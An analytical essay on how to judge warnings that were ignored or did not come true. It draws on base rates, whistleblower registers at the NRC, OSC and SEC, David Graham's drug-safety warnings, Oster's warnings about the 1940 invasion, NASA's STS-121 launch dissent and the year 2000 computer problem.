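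Histories can overstate how often warnings were right even if historians remember some of the false ones. If they remember all 30 true warnings and about six of the 570 false ones, or one in a hundred, then 83 per cent of the remembered warnings were right. If they remember one false warning in ten, the figure is 34 per cent, still almost seven times the true rate of 5 per cent.

A reader who takes the remembered disasters one at a time also cannot tell how well the officials chose which warnings to act on. The officials in the table did no better than chance, because the warnings they acted on were right exactly as often as the ones they ignored. Better officials might also have acted on 400 warnings but caught 45 of the 50 real dangers, so that fewer than one in a hundred of the warnings they ignored were true. They would still have had five disasters, each with an insider whom nobody had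 believed and a file of memos to prove it.

Acting on all 600 ignored warnings might have prevented 30 disasters, but it would also have meant 570 needless precautions, or 19 for every useful one.

### What vindicated warners have in common

Writers on ignored warnings often look for traits shared by the people who were right, and the former White House officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy made a checklist. Typically, those who gave the warnings were experts, they persisted, and their superiors rebuffed them.

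Suppose that 27 of the 30 vindicated warners were experts. If 90 per cent of the 570 mistaken warners were also experts, that adds 513 people, and experts' ignored warnings were right 27 times in 540, or 5 per cent, the same as for everyone else. If only 30 per cent of the mistaken warners were experts, the figure is 27 in 198, or 14 per cent. Expertise could therefore be worthless as evidence or quite useful, depending on how many of the mistaken warners were experts, and a book about the 27 vindicated experts does not include that number.

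Many mistaken warnings probably also came from persistent, knowledgeable people whom officials rebuffed. Most insiders who write to a regulator about a reactor know something about reactors, including those who are wrong. Persistence is partly a result of being ignored, because someone whose manager acts on the first memo has no reason to write a fifth. People with a fixed and mistaken belief also keep writing. Officials rebuffed everyone in a pool of ignored warnings, so within that pool a rebuff has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and can't help distinguish correct warnings from mistaken ones.

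Success tends to make later success easier, and failure makes it harder. In *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2023) show that this can change how much a given success reveals about someone's competence. A scientist who completes a sound study after her managers have cut off her data has probably shown more skill than one who had every help. But the managers' hostility is at most evidence of her ability, and it does not make the danger she warns of more likely to exist.

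### Warnings that regulators have to record

Some American agencies record every warning that reaches them, which gives researchers a set of warnings that nobody selected with hindsight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) receives safety allegations about reactors and other users of nuclear material. The Office of Special Counsel receives disclosures of wrongdoing from federal employees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives tips about financial misconduct and pays for some of them. The figures below come from the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, the Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

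| Agency and period | Warnings received | What came of them |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, 2024 | 261 allegations, typically with one to three concerns in each | Substantiated: 18% of reactor concerns and 39% of materials concerns (five-year averages: 22% and 47%) |
| Office of Special Counsel, year to September 2025 | 2,535 disclosures | 23 referred to agency heads for investigation; among reports completed that year, 30 substantiated the disclosure at least in part and 17 did not |
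| SEC, year to September 2025 | About 27,000 tips | More than $60 million in awards to 48 people |

The agencies count different things, so their success rates, which run from nearly half to a fraction of one per cent, don't show that nuclear workers are hundreds of times more reliable than people who write to the SEC. The SEC pays only for original information, given voluntarily, that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. Somebody who correctly reports a $500,000 fraud gets nothing, as does somebody whose accurate tip the staff never used. Investigations also take years, so most of the people paid in 2025 had probably sent their tips much earlier. Dividing 48 by 27,000 gives roughly the chance of getting an award, which is a poor guide to the chance of being right.

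The SEC's figures also show why it matters whether one counts tips or the people who send them. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Leaving these two people out would nearly double any success rate calculated per tip.

At the Office of Special Counsel, 30 of the 47 disclosures with a clear result (64 per cent) were at least partly right. But the 47 were the few that had passed the office's own screening, and many came from earlier years. From fiscal year 2022 to 2025, new disclosures rose from 928 to 2,535, while the office referred between 19 and 28 a year for investigation. The share referred fell from 2.9 to 0.9 per cent. Federal employees may have begun to send weaker disclosures, but the steady number of referrals looks more like the result of a limit on how many cases the office could or would take on.

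The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, takes the harsher view. Its *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* cites a law firm's analysis that describes a stunning decrease in oversight. It puts the number of referrals in 2025 at 27, while the office's own table lists 23. On either figure, about 99 per cent of that year's disclosures did not lead to a formal investigation by this route, and nobody knows how many of them were true.

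The NRC's figures are the closest of the three to a base rate, because the agency evaluates concerns instead of counting prizes or referrals. But those concerns come not only from insiders who have defied their bosses but also from members of the public, the agency's own inspectors, and companies reporting suspected misconduct by their own staff. The companies supplied 48 per cent of the concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking in 2024.

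The base rate also varies widely from place to place. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists 737 allegations about operating reactors made by people outside the agency between January 2022 and June 2026. Its *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*, which stops a month earlier, gives 128 in which the agency had confirmed at least one concern. That is 17 per cent, with some cases still open. The agency had confirmed a concern in 11 of 20 allegations at River Bend in Louisiana and in 1 of 19 at Quad Cities in Illinois.

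An inspector who applied the national rate to River Bend would have been much too dismissive. But eight of the plant's 11 confirmed allegations arrived in 2023, and several people may have been reporting the same problem. Eight allegations about one faulty valve are weaker evidence about a plant's general reliability than allegations about eight different valves.

### Why "not substantiated" does not mean false

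Investigators can fail to substantiate a warning because they checked it and found it wrong, because they have not finished, because the person who raised it withdrew, or because it was too vague to check. The NRC had examples of each in 2024.

By the end of April 2025 the agency had not substantiated any of the previous year's complaints that an employer had punished someone for raising safety concerns. Most of the complaints that passed its initial legal test were still open. The agency had closed about a quarter of them, and in 83 per cent of those cases the worker had withdrawn. Some workers may have withdrawn because they had no case, others because they wanted to keep working in the industry. At Quad Cities, an anonymous writer alleged that people were afraid to speak up, but gave too little detail for anyone to evaluate the claim.

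When the Office of Special Counsel refers a disclosure, the head of the accused agency runs the inquiry. The office reviews the resulting report, but the agency has an obvious interest in finding nothing, so the 17 negative results in 2025 deserve less trust than they would if an outside investigator had reached them.

Substantiation can also make a warning look more important than it was. The NRC counts an allegation as substantiated if any one of its concerns proves right, even if that concern was minor and the others were wrong. A confirmed lapse in record-keeping counts the same as a confirmed threat to a reactor's cooling. The 22 per cent average is therefore probably too low an estimate of how often complaints were accurate, and much too high an estimate of how often they identified a serious danger.

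Some warnings are never filed. In 2024 inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department of the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns up the chain of command. That year, allegations from people at the plant to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rose from 4 to 20. The company also noticed more concerns from its operations department, but none about discrimination. The NRC saw a marked rise in discrimination concerns, which a researcher with only the company's records would have missed.

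The regulator heard only from insiders willing to report outside their organization. Its register had no entry for the operator who kept silent, or for the one who told a supervisor about a leak and saw it fixed that afternoon. Quick repairs keep true warnings out of the register, while fear keeps out both true and false ones, and perhaps more of the false ones if people who are unsure are the first to keep quiet. These effects bias the register in different directions, so we cannot tell from it whether insiders in general are right more or less often than those who file.

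### David Graham's other warnings

Registers are good for judging a kind of warning, but judging a person requires collecting everything that person warned about. This is rarely possible for famous warners because few of them leave a list, though David Graham did.

Graham was an expert drug-safety scientist who had been at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 20 years. Working with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente, he found that high doses of Merck's painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. He was persistent but rebuffed, and later testified that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions and that one of them had called the study a "scientific rumor". Eight days after that remark, on 30 September 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx because its own trial had confirmed the danger, finding that the drug doubled the risk of heart attack or stroke.

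On 18 November he told the Senate Finance Committee that at least five other drugs worried him, and he named them when a senator asked which ones. According to Time (2004), the FDA announced the next day that all five were "safe and effective". Both sides' forecasts were therefore public before anyone knew the outcomes.

| Drug | What Graham told the Senate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bextra, a painkiller related to Vioxx | The evidence was disturbing and the drug needed very close study | Pfizer withdrew it in April 2005 at the FDA's request, because of heart risks and severe skin reactions |
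| Meridia, for weight loss | It carried risks of raised blood pressure and stroke, and few patients took it long enough to benefit | Abbott withdrew it in October 2010, after a large trial found more heart attacks and strokes |
| Accutane, for severe acne | It caused birth defects, and the FDA had failed for 20 years to control its use | The FDA made a strict registry of patients compulsory in 2006; Roche stopped selling the brand in the US in 2009, citing business reasons, but generic versions stayed on sale |
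| Serevent, for asthma | It raised the risk of dying from asthma | It stayed on sale; in 2010 the FDA ruled out using it for asthma without a second, controlling medicine |
| Crestor, for cholesterol | It caused kidney failure, and more severe muscle damage than its rivals | It stayed on sale and became one of the most widely used drugs of its kind; in March 2005 the FDA rejected a petition to ban it |

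Graham scored two out of five if the test is whether a manufacturer withdrew the drug over safety, and four if it is whether regulators later took his side on the main point. The choice of test depends on what he had claimed. Fox News' *Reviewer Many Rx Drugs Unsafe* reported him as saying that sales of the five should be limited or stopped, but in the transcript he said they needed to be "looked at quite seriously to see whether or not they belong there". That request can hardly turn out to be wrong, so any score has to be based on the specific dangers he described.

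Several of those are open to dispute. Graham had pointed out that Bextra was related to Vioxx, but the FDA removed it partly because of skin reactions that he had not mentioned. Most patients in the Meridia trial had heart disease, and the label already advised such people not to take the drug. Abbott could fairly argue that the trial revealed little about the younger, healthier people the drug was meant for.

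Accutane's danger to unborn children was on the label long before 2004, so Graham was warning about weak controls, and the FDA did tighten them. Serevent's risk was also known by then. In a trial of more than 26,000 people that ended early in 2003, 13 patients on the drug died of asthma, compared with 3 on a placebo, and the FDA had already required its strongest type of label warning. Later trials were reassuring about inhalers that combine drugs like Serevent with a steroid. In 2017 the FDA removed the warning from those combinations but kept it on Serevent itself.

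Graham's warning about Crestor is the clearest miss. The FDA concluded in 2005 that the drug's risk of muscle damage was similar to that of other statins, and saw no convincing evidence that it caused serious kidney injury. The kidney question is still not fully settled. In 2022 Shin and colleagues compared American patients' records and found slightly more kidney failure among people taking Crestor's active ingredient than among those on a rival statin. But the difference was small, may reflect how doctors chose who took which drug, and is far from what Graham described.

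Even two out of five is a strong record. Downing and colleagues, in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), followed 222 new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Manufacturers withdrew three for safety reasons, and about a third of the 222 had some new safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a public alert. Graham chose drugs already under suspicion, so he should have beaten those averages, and five is a very small sample. But his warnings still held up better than the FDA's blanket assurance about all five drugs.

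Graham also told the senators that he had recommended the withdrawal of 12 drugs during his career and that only two were still on the market. The ten withdrawals are weaker evidence of his accuracy than they would be if his recommendations had not helped bring them about. Lotronex, a drug he said he had helped to get withdrawn, had returned in 2002 with restrictions. A complete record would also include the drugs he examined and thought safe, because a safety officer can err by failing to warn as well as by raising a false alarm.

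### Forecasters with one famous success

Graham's record held up reasonably well when someone counted the rest of it. Economic forecasters who make a famous prediction tend to have worse records. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal.

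A simple case shows how this can happen. Say that a forecaster wants to estimate some quantity that averages zero and follows a bell curve. The only clue is a measurement equal to the true value plus a random error, and the error varies as much as the quantity itself does. The best estimate multiplies the measurement by

variance of the quantity ÷ (variance of the quantity + variance of the error),

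which here is one half. If the measurement is 3, a careful forecaster predicts 1.5, because a reading that high is probably part error. A forecaster who overreacts predicts 3. On the rare occasions when the true value is 3, the second forecaster looks brilliant. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises the argument, forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls in the first place.

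Over many forecasts the difference might look like this, with invented figures for 100 quarters, five of which brought a crisis:

| | Careful forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Crises predicted | 2 | 30 |
| Correct predictions of a crisis | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 1 | 26 |
| Crises missed | 4 | 1 |

People who remember only the crises will prefer the bold forecaster by four to one, even though the bold forecaster made 27 mistakes over the whole record and the careful one made five.

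The newspaper data covered three years of experts' forecasts of interest rates and inflation. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that the experts known for a big success against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long run. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues expected low inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

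A critic on the finance blog Daily Speculations complains that the data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and suggests that the researchers may have picked a convenient starting point. The post offers no evidence of that, and the model and the experiments do not depend on those years. Still, three calm years of American economic history are weak support for a general rule about experts. Denrell also goes further than he needs to when he says, in Warwick's summary, that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. That depends on how many bold predictions the person made, since two hits in two attempts are better evidence of skill than two hits in forty.

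The result may not apply as well to insiders. Economists mostly work from the same public statistics, so an unusual forecast often reflects an overreaction. But an engineer who has seen a crack in a dam may be making an extreme prediction because she has extreme evidence. Graham's position was closer to the engineer's, since he had spent nearly three years on his Vioxx study.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure when some mistakes do far more harm than others. In the table, the bold forecaster has 25 more false alarms than the careful one but misses three fewer crises. If missing a crisis does more harm than about eight false alarms, the bold forecaster is more useful, despite being wrong five times as often. A government might sensibly employ somebody like that to watch for epidemics, but it should know about the false alarms and should not mistake the person for a good judge of probabilities.

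### Studying the attacks that failed

Historians of intelligence can correct part of the selection bias by looking for warnings that worked. Ariel Levite, an Israeli security scholar, made this case in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987). Most earlier research on surprise attacks had examined only cases in which the victim was caught off guard. A researcher who finds rivalry between agencies before every such attack still does not know whether rivalry was also present when warnings succeeded.

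Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later. By June 1942 American naval codebreakers could read enough Japanese traffic to give Admiral Chester Nimitz the target and the approximate date. He positioned his aircraft carriers to meet the attack, and they sank four Japanese carriers. Analysts in Hawaii and Washington had disagreed about the target before Midway too, so disagreement alone cannot explain the disaster at Pearl Harbor. Levite thought the main difference was the quality of the information. The Americans had a precise warning in 1942 and nothing comparable in 1941. Historians who blamed officials for ignoring a warning at Pearl Harbor assumed that a good one had existed.

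The two cases also differ because the United States was already at war in June 1942, so Nimitz did not have to be persuaded that Japan might attack. A peacetime official has to accept that an attack is coming, as Stalin failed to do, before the date and place are of much use. The comparison is good evidence that precise information helps, but weaker evidence that imprecise information explains most failures.

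Erik Dahl, a former American naval intelligence officer, extended the method in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He re-examined Pearl Harbor and Midway, and studied terrorist attacks alongside plots that the authorities had stopped. He concluded that prevention requires both a precise warning of a particular attack and a decision-maker willing to listen. General warnings of a growing threat were often available before the disasters but seldom led anyone to act. In an earlier article, *The Plots that Failed* (2011), he collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets. Informants, undercover officers and tips from the public had uncovered many of them, which suggests that specific, low-level reports are more useful than broad strategic assessments.

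Dahl's explanation can become circular if researchers judge how receptive officials were by whether they acted on the warning. To avoid this, a researcher would need to measure receptiveness from something officials had done before the warning arrived. A list of failed plots also includes some that would have collapsed without the police, and the same difficulty affects every averted danger.

Levite and Dahl include warnings of real dangers that people acted on as well as ones that people ignored, but they still leave out false warnings. Their comparisons can show how true warnings that worked differ from true warnings that failed, which is useful to somebody who wants to be heard. An official with an unverified warning has a different problem, because the warning may be false.

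### Which lessons survive the count

The evidence does not support the claim that ignored insiders are usually right. In the registers where someone checked the concerns, a minority of those about reactors and a little under half of those about nuclear materials held up, and both figures include minor concerns. The evidence also does not support the idea that courage or rejection distinguishes truthful warners from others.

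The case for investigating insiders' warnings is stronger. If inspectors can confirm about one reactor concern in every five they check, few other uses of their time are likely to be as worthwhile, because a check is a very small burden compared with an accident. But this doesn't by itself justify doing whatever the insider wants. Shutting down a reactor over an unexamined allegation would require a much better than one-in-five chance that the allegation was right, unless the danger it described was catastrophic.

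The case for protecting people who speak up also holds, because at plants like Saint Lucie most operators would not take safety concerns to their own managers. But the Office of Special Counsel's number of referrals stayed flat, which suggests that inviting reports does little good without people to investigate them.

Someone's good record is a reason to listen to them, provided that somebody has counted the misses. Graham's list justified taking his next warning seriously, while Sohn's rankings were a reason to be cautious about Sohn's. Precision also helps, because officials can check a precise warning and act on it. But a precise warning can still be false. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball gave detailed descriptions of weapons laboratories that did not exist.

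## Sorting the warnings that did not come true

Curveball's laboratories had never existed, so his warnings were wrong from the start. Other warnings do not come true even though the danger was real. An attack may be delayed, somebody may repair a fault in time, or a risky launch may go well. A researcher who judges warnings only by whether the predicted event happened on time will count all of these as false alarms and get a base rate that is too low.

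| Kind of warning | The situation when someone gave it | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | The danger was not there | Inside records with no trace of the plan or fault; an inspection that finds nothing wrong |
| Postponed | The danger was there, but its timing changed | A record of the delay; preparations that stay in place |
| Averted | The danger was there, and somebody removed it | A record of the fault and its repair; worse results where nobody acted |
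| Correct about a risk that did not materialise | Harm was possible but not certain | Results of many similar attempts; near misses; physical tests |

A warning that did not come true is a false alarm only if it was mistaken. In January 1939, for example, the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, leaked a report that Germany would invade the Netherlands the next month. The report was disinformation, but it helped change British policy towards Europe.

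The best evidence is usually in the files of the people who planned the attack, ran the machine or made the repairs. Outsiders may wait years to see those files, and some will have disappeared. Until the evidence is available, the researcher should list the warning as undetermined and give the base rate as a range. If a ministry received 200 warnings, of which 10 came true, 160 were clearly mistaken and 30 remain undetermined, the base rate is between 5 and 20 per cent.

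### Oster's dates and Hitler's orders

Hans Oster was a colonel in the Abwehr who hated Hitler and had planned a coup in 1938. His friend Major Bert Sas was the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. According to Stoddard, a writer on military history, Oster hoped that a failed offensive in the west would turn Germans against the Nazis, so he set out to warn the countries Germany planned to invade. He had no direct access to the invasion plans and pieced them together from briefings.

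Oster's warnings to Sas changed over the autumn of 1939. On 9 October Sas told the Belgian embassy in Berlin that a German friend knew of a plan to march through Belgium. *Extrait du Bulletin : Long prologue catastrophe 10 mai 1940* (Vanwelkenhuyzen, 2021) quotes the embassy's telegram to Brussels, which adds that the plan avoided the Netherlands. *Majoor Sas en kolonel Oster* (Tigchelaar, 2005) reports that by 20 October Oster had concluded that the Netherlands would be attacked too. On 7 November he told Sas that the attack would come on the 12th.

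Historians can check that date against the German orders, which American prosecutors collected for the Nuremberg trials as document C-72 (Keitel, 1939). Keitel, the chief of the German high command, signed some of the orders, and his operations chief, Alfred Jodl, signed the rest. In the orders, the day of the attack is "A-day".

| Date of Hitler's decision | Earliest date for the attack | Reason in the order |
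|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1939 | Three days later than planned | Weather and railways |
| 9 November | 19 November | Weather |
| 13 November | 22 November | Weather |
| 16 November | 26 November | Weather |
| 20 November | 3 December | Weather |
| 27 November | 9 December | None |
| 4 December | 11 December | None |
| 6 December | 17 December | None |
| 12 December | 1 January 1940 | None |
| 27 December | 9 January | Weather |
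| 10 January | 17 January | None |
| 13 January | Probably 20 January | Weather |
| 7 May | To be ordered one day ahead | Weather |
| 9 May | 10 May, at 5.35 a.m. | None |

The date Oster gave Sas, the 12th, had been correct, but Hitler postponed the attack the same day Oster passed it on. Either Oster had not yet heard or he had spoken to Sas first. Sas took the night train to The Hague, and the next morning he raised two fingers and swore to the Dutch commander-in-chief and three ministers that the attack would begin on the 12th.

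Under a timetable of 29 November in the same document, Hitler was to choose the date five days ahead but could still stop the attack until 11 p.m. the night before. An agent in Berlin could therefore know that Hitler had ordered an attack for a certain day, but not that it would happen. Sas swore that it would happen. His exact words were wrong, but what Oster knew about the plan was either accurate or a few hours out of date.

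C-72 is weaker support for the reports that followed. Tigchelaar mentions that Sas heard a new date in December but does not say which, so we cannot compare it with the orders. Hitler moved the date four times that month, so even a perfectly accurate source would have looked unreliable. Sas also reported in December that the Germans would use parachute troops, which does match the order of 10 January telling the German airborne division to prepare to seize the heart of the Dutch defences.

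### How the Dutch received the warnings

By Tigchelaar's account, the ministers told Sas on 8 November that they did not believe a word of his story, but their actions the next day suggest otherwise. The government cancelled all leave and ordered about 40,000 soldiers back to their posts. *Alle verloven in Nederland ingetrokken*, a Dutch chronicle entry for that day, adds that the defence minister ordered the flooding of more than 5,000 hectares in front of the army's main defensive line. About 2,000 people had to leave their homes, and the state bought their cattle. A British source had given the same warning, so Sas was not the only reason for the alert.

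Eelco van Kleffens, the foreign minister, described the wait in *The Gathering Storm*, a chapter of his wartime memoir. By the afternoon of Saturday 11 November, his department had made every preparation for an attack at dawn. Then messages arrived that something in the German plans had changed. At half past five the German envoy came, looking relieved, with news by telegram that Berlin was considering a Dutch and Belgian offer to mediate. Germany did not invade on Sunday, and Sas returned to Berlin the next day with no credibility left.

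The Dutch general staff had begun to suspect, with some reason, that the Germans were using Sas to spread false information. On 9 November German security agents kidnapped two British intelligence officers at Venlo, on the Dutch border, after luring them there with a story about senior German officers who wanted to overthrow Hitler. Dirk Klop, a Dutch lieutenant who had been Sas's assistant in Berlin, was fatally wounded in the kidnapping. A real conspirator such as Oster would have told much the same story as the false ones, so the story itself was no reason to trust him.

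Sas's record was a better guide, because in late June he had reported that Germany would probably attack Poland at the beginning of September, and it attacked on the 1st. The staff could also have asked whether the German army had left the border after 12 November, since troops usually stay in place after a postponement.

In January 1940 a German plane carrying attack plans was forced to land in Belgium. The Dutch commander-in-chief, General Reynders, thought the plans were a trick, even after Sas confirmed from Berlin that they were real. *The Gathering Storm* recalls that Dutch intelligence could not understand why the Belgians were so alarmed. *Nazi Plans*, a New Zealand newspaper report, quotes a better guess from the London Times, that wintry weather had probably settled the question for the moment. Hitler's order of 13 January postponed the attack because of the weather.

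On 3 April Oster told Sas that Germany would invade Denmark and Norway on the 9th, and this time the date was right. Stoddard believes that this restored some of Sas's credibility, but it cannot have restored much. According to Sas's 1948 testimony to a Dutch inquiry, summarised in the German political journal APuZ (1955), Oster told him on 3 May that the offensive was days away but advised him not to report it yet, because The Hague would not believe him. The failed dates had produced a cry-wolf effect so strong that even the source was holding back. The next day the foreign minister, who had heard a similar warning from the Vatican, asked the Dutch envoy in Berlin for news. Sas had the envoy reply that the invasion would come in the middle of the following week, and it came on the Friday of that week.

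Stoddard's account differs here, saying that Sas reported to his government at once on 3 May. Sas's testimony is closer to the events, though he was defending his record eight years later. One detail can be checked against Keitel's order of 9 May. Sas recalled Oster telling him that evening that half past nine was the critical hour, after which Hitler would not call off the attack. The order required the final code word to reach the armed forces by 9.30 p.m.

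Oster went into the high command's headquarters at that hour and came out 20 minutes later and said there was no counter-order. Sas telephoned The Hague and said he had received "letter 210", a code in which 200 meant invasion and the last two digits gave the day. About an hour and a half later, the head of the Dutch foreign intelligence section rang back. He said he had heard bad news about an operation on Sas's wife and asked whether Sas had consulted all the doctors. Sas replied angrily that he had, and that the operation would take place at daybreak.

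### What one safe flight proves

Oster's warnings concerned a decision that someone had already made, but many warnings from engineers concern a risk, which can be real even if no accident follows. In June 2006 NASA held a review to decide whether to launch the space shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. About 20 senior officials voted, and two opposed the launch, as Kestenbaum (2006) reported for American public radio. They were Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Discovery took off on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later.

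O'Connor and Scolese were worried about 37 pieces of insulating foam, known as ice-frost ramps, on the shuttle's fuel tank. Foam from a different part of the tank had punched a hole in the wing of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and its seven astronauts died on the way home. NASA had designed a new ramp, but it failed in wind-tunnel tests, and managers decided to fly with the old one. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), O'Connor and Scolese wrote that NASA should redesign the ramp before flying.

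Those who warned against launching STS-121 did not predict a disaster on that flight. Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006) explains that NASA's engineers had classed the ramps as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes propulsion engineers from three NASA centres, who used a similar timescale and said a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program".

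If each flight carries the same risk p, the chance of at least one disaster in n flights is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If "probable" means an even chance over 100 flights, the chance of such damage on each flight is about 1 in 145. If it means nine chances in ten, the chance is about 1 in 44. Even at the higher figure, the engineers' estimate gave Discovery about a 98 per cent chance of escaping such damage. Over the roughly 17 flights that NASA still planned, the chance of at least one disaster would have been between 11 and 32 per cent.

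A safe landing was therefore what the critics expected as well as what Griffin expected, and it is poor evidence about who was right:

| Risk on each flight | Chance that 1 flight is safe | Chance that 10 in a row are safe | Chance that 25 in a row are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 35% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 90% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

Suppose somebody thought before the launch that a risk of 1 in 10 and a risk of 1 in 100 were equally likely. A safe flight has a 99 per cent chance under the lower risk and a 90 per cent chance under the higher one, so one safe flight reduces the probability of the higher risk from 50 per cent to about 48. Twenty-five safe flights in a row would favour the lower risk by more than ten to one, but only if the design stayed the same throughout.

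The two men also made clear that they feared for the shuttle and not for its crew. Foam might damage Discovery too badly for it to return, but the astronauts could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. For that reason, neither man appealed against Griffin's decision. A short retelling that omits this distinction, such as "NASA's safety chief said the crew would die, and they came back," wrongly attributes a false alarm to O'Connor.

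None of this proves that the risk was as high as they thought. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's human spaceflight, considered serious damage extremely unlikely. O'Connor himself placed the ramps "just barely" in the unacceptable range. The foam that fell is better evidence of the risk than the safe landing. The heaviest piece of ramp known to have come off in flight weighed about 0.09 pounds, while computer models allowed for pieces of up to 0.2 pounds, enough to cause a catastrophe if one broke away at the worst time and place. The piece that destroyed Columbia weighed 1.67 pounds. Engineers who record the size of the pieces that fall on every flight can learn about the risk without waiting for an accident.

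### Near misses

People often take a narrow escape as a sign of safety. NASA's managers did this with damage on earlier flights before they lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people respond to near misses, which they define as events in which chance helped to avert a failure.

In one experiment, people judged the manager of a fictional space mission that succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble but survived by luck. They rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one who failed, although only luck had saved his mission from failure. Both students and NASA staff did this. This is a form of outcome bias, and it means an organisation may promote someone for a decision that nearly wrecked a mission.

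In another experiment, people had to decide whether to drive a rover across Mars with a severe dust storm on the way. They knew that such a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. According to the online supplement to Dillon and Tinsley, everybody saw the same failure data, and one group also read about near misses in which rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed. The researchers later reported in the Harvard Business Review that about three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Dillon and Tinsley argue that the near misses did not change the calculated risk but made it feel smaller.

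Some of those drivers may have been reasoning well. The less likely an escape would be if a warning were true, the more reason it gives to doubt the warning. If the risk really were 40 per cent, a rover would survive three storms in a row only about 22 per cent of the time, so three escapes would be a fair reason to doubt the figure. They would give almost no reason to doubt a claimed risk of 1 in 100, because a rover facing that risk would survive three storms about 97 per cent of the time.

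Leaders may be able to help staff recognise near misses. Design World describes a study of problems on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. Staff were more likely to recognise a near miss when the project's importance was clear to them and when their leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. The study used NASA's records rather than an experiment, so other differences between the projects may explain part of the result.

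### The year 2000 problem

Warnings about averted dangers are the hardest to judge, because removing a danger also removes the proof that it was there. The best-known dispute concerns computers and the year 2000. For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a program might read "00" as 1900. The Canadian consultant Peter de Jager publicised the problem in a 1993 magazine article called *Doomsday 2000*. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a resulting global recession at 70 per cent. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

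A United States Senate committee titled its final report on the year 2000 computer problem *Crisis Averted*. There is good evidence that the fault was real. In the 1990s a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Engineers who set computers' clocks forward could watch programs fail, repair them and run the test again. Some faults remained in 2000, when a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the chance that their babies had Down's syndrome.

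Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, reply that people who did little also suffered little. A common example is Italy, which spent far less than the United States. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses had made no repairs. On the first working day of January, the government agency that supports small businesses received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the normal number. If the gloomiest forecasts had been right, far more of the businesses that made no repairs should have had trouble.

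The comparison is slightly unfair to the people who made the repairs. Small shops mostly ran software that large companies had fixed for all their customers, and countries that started late could use repairs that others had paid for. Places with few old computers also had less reason to spend money. A shop can correct a wrong date on an invoice by hand, but a bank cannot correct millions of accounts that way. The lack of trouble at small businesses is therefore strong evidence against a general collapse, but weak evidence about what would have happened to an unrepaired bank.

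The warnings about the year 2000 belong in more than one row of the table. The warning that old programs would miscalculate dates was correct, and repairs prevented much of the harm. The forecasts of economic collapse were probably mistaken. Some of the money spent on repairs was probably wasted, since many organisations paid for full repairs in advance when they could have waited to see what broke.

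### When "averted" becomes an excuse

Anyone whose warning fails can claim that the warning itself prevented the disaster. The claim is sometimes true, but nothing in a quiet outcome can refute it. A claim that a danger was averted should therefore pass four checks:

1. The warning named a particular harm, so that it is clear what people are supposed to have averted.
2. Somebody did something before the date that could have prevented that harm.
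3. Records or tests show that the fault or plan was still there when they did it.
4. Similar places where nobody acted did worse.

The claim that repairs kept banks running in January 2000 passes the first three tests, and cases like the Sheffield hospital give it some support on the fourth. The claim that repairs saved civilisation fails the third test, because nobody found faults that could have ended civilisation.

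Van Kleffens made a more modest claim of the same kind. On 7 November 1939, Queen Wilhelmina and King Leopold of Belgium offered to mediate, and he suggested that their offer might have postponed the attack planned for 12 November. The plan was real and the offer came in time, so his claim passes the first three checks. For the fourth, the best comparison is with the period after Germany rejected the offer in mid-November, when Hitler kept postponing the attack until January, usually because of the weather. He also gave weather and railways as the reason in his order of 7 November. He may have had motives that he kept out of his orders, but the offer was probably not why he postponed the attack.

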